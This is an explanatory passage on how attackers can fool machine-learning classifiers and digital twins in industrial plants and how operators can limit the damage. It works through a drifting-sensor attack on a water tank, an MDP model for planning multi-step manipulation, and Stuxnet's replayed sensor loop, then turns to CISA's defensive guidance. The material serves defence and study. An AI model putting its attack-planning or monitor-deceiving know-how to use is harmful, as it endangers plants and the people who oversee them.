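A wrong output reaches the physical side fastest through an automatic command. At the water tank, the label "normal" lets the twin send a new inflow target, and the controller begins to move the valve at once. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) describes a nuclear testbed with a similar link. A learned model reads sensor values from a simulated power plant and makes predictions or decisions, which the simulator can apply to the plant's controls. A real industrial controller can also run part of the simulated plant. Because the plant is simulated, a wrong output can't hurt anyone, and engineers can see what it would do before they install the model in a real plant.

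The testbed's design also suggests how tampering with stored data could have an immediate effect. Its three-dimensional model of the plant gets live values from a historian, which collects them from the controller. An intruder who altered the newest entries would make the model show the plant's current state incorrectly, and would also corrupt any training data that engineers later took from the historian.

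An operator decides more slowly and may reject a bad recommendation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, addresses this route in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with other US agencies and partners in six countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand.

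The third route needs no command. CISA and its partners give an invented example in which a company wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. In a related example, the maintenance software can read the plant's data but cannot write to its controls. Even with read-only access, if the software wrongly labels a failing bearing "healthy", the bearing can still stay in the machine. The only risk the agencies list for the generator is replacing equipment too early, although missing the failure would presumably cost more.

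To hide a failure for a month, an attacker might have to fool the classifier the whole time. Suppose the classifier returns one label a day, each attempt to fool it succeeds 90% of the time, and a single correct warning is enough to bring a mechanic. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed on all 30 days only about 4% of the time. In practice they wouldn't be independent, since a false signal that works on Monday will probably work on Tuesday. If the twin opens a valve automatically, the attacker may need to succeed only once.

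### Missed faults and false alarms

When the classifier misses a fault, nobody has a reason to look for it, so the damage can grow until someone notices it by other means. A false alarm that stops the plant is obvious immediately, and the engineers who investigate it may find the false data. An attacker who repeatedly stops production therefore runs a greater risk of discovery than one who hides a leak.

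Whether an unnecessary stop or a missed fault costs more depends on the plant. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs £10,000 and a missed fault costs £1 million. Stopping is then cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. But if the twin stops the plant on such weak evidence, an attacker can easily trigger a stop, and a hundred forced stops would cost as much as one missed fault.

Shutting down can still be the right response to an intrusion. In *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), CISA and other US government bodies advise that shutting down after an intruder reaches a safety network can limit the harm to financial loss. They add that an owner might keep operating if the intruder had reached only a disconnected engineering workstation.

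This advice assumes that stopping is safe, which is not true of every machine. For example, if a false "faulty" label shut the tank's inlet, the level could fall through its whole safe range in 18 minutes. Similarly, stopping a pump to protect it could wreck the hot equipment it cools.

An attacker can also use false alarms to make operators more likely to miss a real fault later. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and add to their mental workload, which can lead to further mistakes. After a week of false alarms about the same pump, an operator may well ignore a correct one.

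### How an action changes the next readings

In the slow attack on the water tank, the level sensor's error grew by 2 millimetres with each reading. If the attacker stops increasing the error once the sensor reads 100 millimetres too low, the residual soon returns to zero, because the twin predicts each reading from the last and a constant error does not affect the change between readings.

When the reported level falls to 600 millimetres, the real level is 700. The twin raises the inflow to 2.4 cubic metres an hour, as its rule requires. Three minutes later, the real and reported levels have both risen by 10 millimetres, and the inlet meter correctly shows 2.4. All the new readings agree with the twin's prediction because its command produced the change they record.

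The level reported to the twin still swings between about 600 and 700 millimetres, but the real level swings between about 700 and 800. At the top of each swing, the water may rise a few millimetres past the safe limit. A flow-balance check would not detect the error, because the reported level rises and falls at exactly the rate expected from the flow meter readings.

A false alarm can create a real emergency. If an attacker triggers one just as the twin is about to lower the inflow, the twin withholds its command and the water reaches the limit about half an hour later. The historian then shows an alarm followed by a dangerously high level, and an engineer could mistake the false alarm for an early warning. Retraining the classifier on this record as if the alarm were correct would reinforce the error.

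### An attacker who plans several steps ahead

Most experiments described so far tested a single model or detector. A cyber-physical system may use several classifiers, and an attacker who can't cause the final failure directly might first push the system into a state where that failure is easier to cause. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the best sequence of steps.

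A Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated choices with uncertain results, can model the attacker's problem. It consists of the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for reaching particular states. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

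The attacker in this model knows all the system's states and the actions that connect them, but knows little about the classifiers. An attack on them therefore succeeds only some of the time. If the system is in state s and the attacker tries to make it take action a†, the probability that it moves to state s′ is:

T(s, a†, s′) = α × I(a†, s′) + (1 − α) × Σ P(a | s) × I(a, s′)

Here α is the probability that the attack succeeds, which can differ for each state and action. I is 1 if the action leads to s′ and 0 otherwise. P(a | s) is the probability that the system would take action a if nobody interfered, and the sum covers all the actions available in state s. The first term is the case where the attack succeeds, and the second is the case where it fails and the system behaves as usual.

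Choi and colleagues illustrate the model with a self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. If the car tends to slow down for obstacles, a fake obstacle may be enough. If it tends to drive around them, the attacker may have to fake a blockage across several lanes. The best attack on a car that is keeping its lane also depends on how easily the attacker could fool the models the car will use later, when slowing down or parking.

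In this example, Choi and colleagues write that the attacker will favour the route with the smaller probability of success. This seems to be a slip, because their formula implies the opposite.

#### A direct attack and a detour

Suppose a plant can be at full load, at reduced load or stopped, and an attacker wants to stop it. At full load, an attempt to stop it directly succeeds with probability 0.05 at each step, while an attempt to reduce its load succeeds with probability 0.6. At reduced load, an attempt to stop the plant succeeds with probability 0.5, perhaps because the plant shuts down more readily when something already seems wrong. If an attempt fails, the plant stays in its current state.

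If each attempt is independent, the average number of steps is 1 divided by the probability of success:

direct attack = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 steps

detour = (1 ÷ 0.6) + (1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 3.7 steps

The detour requires two successes instead of one, but it is more than five times faster. Even if the plant returned to full load after each failed attempt to stop it, the detour would still be faster, averaging about 5.3 steps.

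Strengthening one classifier might help less than engineers expect. If they cut the attacker's chance of forcing a reduced load from 0.6 to 0.1, the detour would take an average of 12 steps, still fewer than the 20 for the direct attack. The direct attack becomes faster only when that chance falls below about 0.056, and it would still stop the plant.

Choi and colleagues multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. One can also read this factor as the chance that the attacker goes unnoticed during a step. If that chance is 90%, the direct attack succeeds undetected about 31% of the time and the detour about 69%.

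A deadline can change the best choice. With two steps left, the detour has a 30% chance of success, while trying the direct attack twice has about a 10% chance. With one step left, only the direct attack can work.

Choi and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress and report no field tests. They assume the attacker knows every probability of success and that these probabilities never change. In a real plant, an attack that has just failed may be likely to fail again, which would make both averages too low. They also leave out attacks that miss, where the system takes neither its usual action nor the one the attacker wanted. A miss might trip an alarm or put the plant in a state where it is harder to stop.

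They leave defence to later work but ask how engineers might change the states to make a system more robust. In the example, the plant could require confirmation from a separate sensor before stopping because of reduced load. If this cut the last probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the detour would take almost 22 steps and lose its advantage.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the standard example of physical damage combined with false readings. Langner (2013) analysed Stuxnet's code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two different attacks on the plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed.

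The earlier attack targeted the centrifuges' protection system, which isolated failing machines and released excess gas pressure. The malware intercepted the signals between the controller's own program and the equipment, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop. The control program kept running, but it received false inputs and its commands had no effect. The operators' screens and the alarm software also received normal values.

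Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. Separate pressure controllers should have opened exhaust valves to release the gas. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers registered any pressure as normal.

The later attack raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them to 120 revolutions a minute and then brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. *Dynamic Watermarking* links the 21-second recording to the destructive speeds, but Langner found that this attack did not use the recording. The malware suspended the ordinary control program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speed, and any screen that read that memory would have shown that speed.

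Langner points out that staff could have heard whole groups of 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound would have been an independent check on the screens, which the malware could falsify. CISA and its partners similarly recommend training staff to check AI outputs against their own senses or separate readings of vibration, temperature or voltage.

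Neither attack involved a machine-learning classifier. Stuxnet shows that attackers can manipulate equipment while its operators see normal readings, as Voas and colleagues fear could happen with a twin, but it provides no evidence about how easily anyone could fool a learned model. The amount of damage Stuxnet did is also uncertain. Langner writes that nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

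### Recorded attacks on industrial systems

CISA's zero-trust guidance lists other malware built for industrial systems: CrashOverride, Havex, BlackEnergy 2 and 3, Incontroller, and Trisis (another name for Triton). The guidance does not describe any of them as an attack on a classifier. Langner's analysis, the NIST report by Voas and colleagues, and the paper by Choi and colleagues do not record such an attack on a working digital twin either.

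This is weak evidence that none has happened. CISA notes that industrial systems often keep few logs, which makes incidents harder to investigate. An engineer who found that a classifier had missed a fault might blame a worn sensor, and that would be hard to disprove without a record of the original readings.

### Limits on what the twin can do

Engineers can limit the damage from a wrong label by restricting what the twin can do, even if they don't know how the attacker produced the label. These restrictions work best when they don't depend on the twin's software or data.

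A hard-wired interlock is a physical device, like the tank's float, that overrides the control software at a fixed limit. An intruder on the network can't switch it off, but it prevents only the danger it was designed for. The float would stop an overflow but wouldn't keep the tank from running dry. Stuxnet's pressure attack shows the risk of using programmable controllers for protection, because the malware took over the system that should have stopped the attack.

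A controller can restrict commands to a set range, which takes effect before the equipment reaches its limit. The tank's controller could reject any inflow target outside 1.6 to 2.4 cubic metres an hour, whatever the twin requested. If the outflow stayed at 2.0, water starting at 650 millimetres would then take at least 45 minutes to reach either end of its safe range of 500 to 800 millimetres. Without the command range, an inflow of 3.6 would raise the water to 800 millimetres in about 11 minutes, and a closed inlet would lower it to 500 in 9.

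A range limits how fast the level changes, but not how far. The controller could also have a timer that sets the inflow to 2.0 after 40 minutes at 2.4. Normal swings last about half an hour, so the timer would rarely interfere. It would stop a twin that never lowered the inflow, but not the attack in which the sensor reads 100 millimetres too low, because the swings in that attack are about as long as normal ones.

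#### Human approval

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They warn that problems in a fully active system can get worse before anyone notices. Waiting for a person's approval adds a delay, however, which may be too long for fast machinery.

Operator approval is less useful when the work is repetitive. The tank's twin changes the inflow about every half hour, so the operator receives about 17,500 approval requests a year. If an attacker caused one bad command a year, the operator would have to notice it among thousands of good ones. The operator may also see the same false level as the twin, and approving the command would then be sensible.

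The agencies suggest adding points for human intervention that depend on safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the system's state. For example, the tank's twin could ask for approval only when two separate level sensors differed by more than 20 millimetres. The operator would get far fewer requests and would have a reason to be suspicious of each one. An attacker who controlled both sensors could still avoid triggering a request.

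#### Fallback control

CISA and its partners also want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when an AI system fails. They ask operators to set performance and safety thresholds for switching, and to make sure their emergency procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

For the tank, two float switches could open the inlet at 550 millimetres and close it at 750. They would control the level less precisely than the twin but wouldn't need its model or its sensors. With this fallback, a false alarm would reduce the plant's efficiency slightly but wouldn't leave the valve stuck in its last position.

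Manual control also depends on operators who still know how to run the plant by hand. An operator who last did so five years ago might be slower and make more mistakes, especially during an attack. Regular practice would help and would also test whether the fallback works.

#### Zero-trust networks

In older designs, a device on the plant's internal network can often communicate with other devices without proving its identity. A zero-trust network does not trust a user or device merely because of its location. It checks identity and context before granting access, and its designers assume that an intruder is already inside.

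CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems and setting permissions for individual data points in a controller. The tank's twin could then be allowed to read the level and the two flows but change only the inflow target. An intruder who took over the twin could still send bad targets, but could not change the controller's command range or switch off its timer.

Most industrial networks use neither authentication nor encryption. The guidance generally prioritizes digital signatures over encryption. A signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it since, whereas encryption hides its contents. Encryption can also delay messages, and an expired certificate could interrupt communication. If messages are signed but not encrypted, the equipment can keep working after a certificate expires.

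A signature would reveal that an intruder had altered the tank's readings on their way to the twin, but not that a sensor was miscalibrated. The checks also need exceptions, because an operator must be able to reach the controls in an emergency even if the login system fails. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends short-lived accounts and strict auditing, since an intruder could use the same access.

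Old equipment is a further obstacle because industrial devices can stay in service for decades, and many can't run modern security software. The guidance suggests protecting the network around them instead, for example with gateways that add encryption and authentication, or with hardware that lets data travel only one way. It also warns that separation can fail when people bridge isolated networks or misconfigure access rules.

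### What official guidance asks of plant operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies ask operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems.

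Much of the detailed advice concerns access and testing. The plant should send data out to the AI system, so that the system does not need a permanent connection into the plant's network. Operators should test the AI away from production first, then in a more realistic setup with real hardware. They should also ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to let operators switch it off.

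Once the system is running, operators should record its inputs and outputs and log its decisions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from those of people and other machines. They should define safe operating limits and know the ratio of false alarms to real faults. The agencies tell operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and to test the AI regularly for weaknesses.

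All of this is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mainly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They leave open whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for this use.

They advise operators to keep retraining models on new plant data to improve accuracy and reduce both false alarms and missed faults. Frequent updates also make poisoning easier, which is the same compromise as in the heat exchanger's twin.
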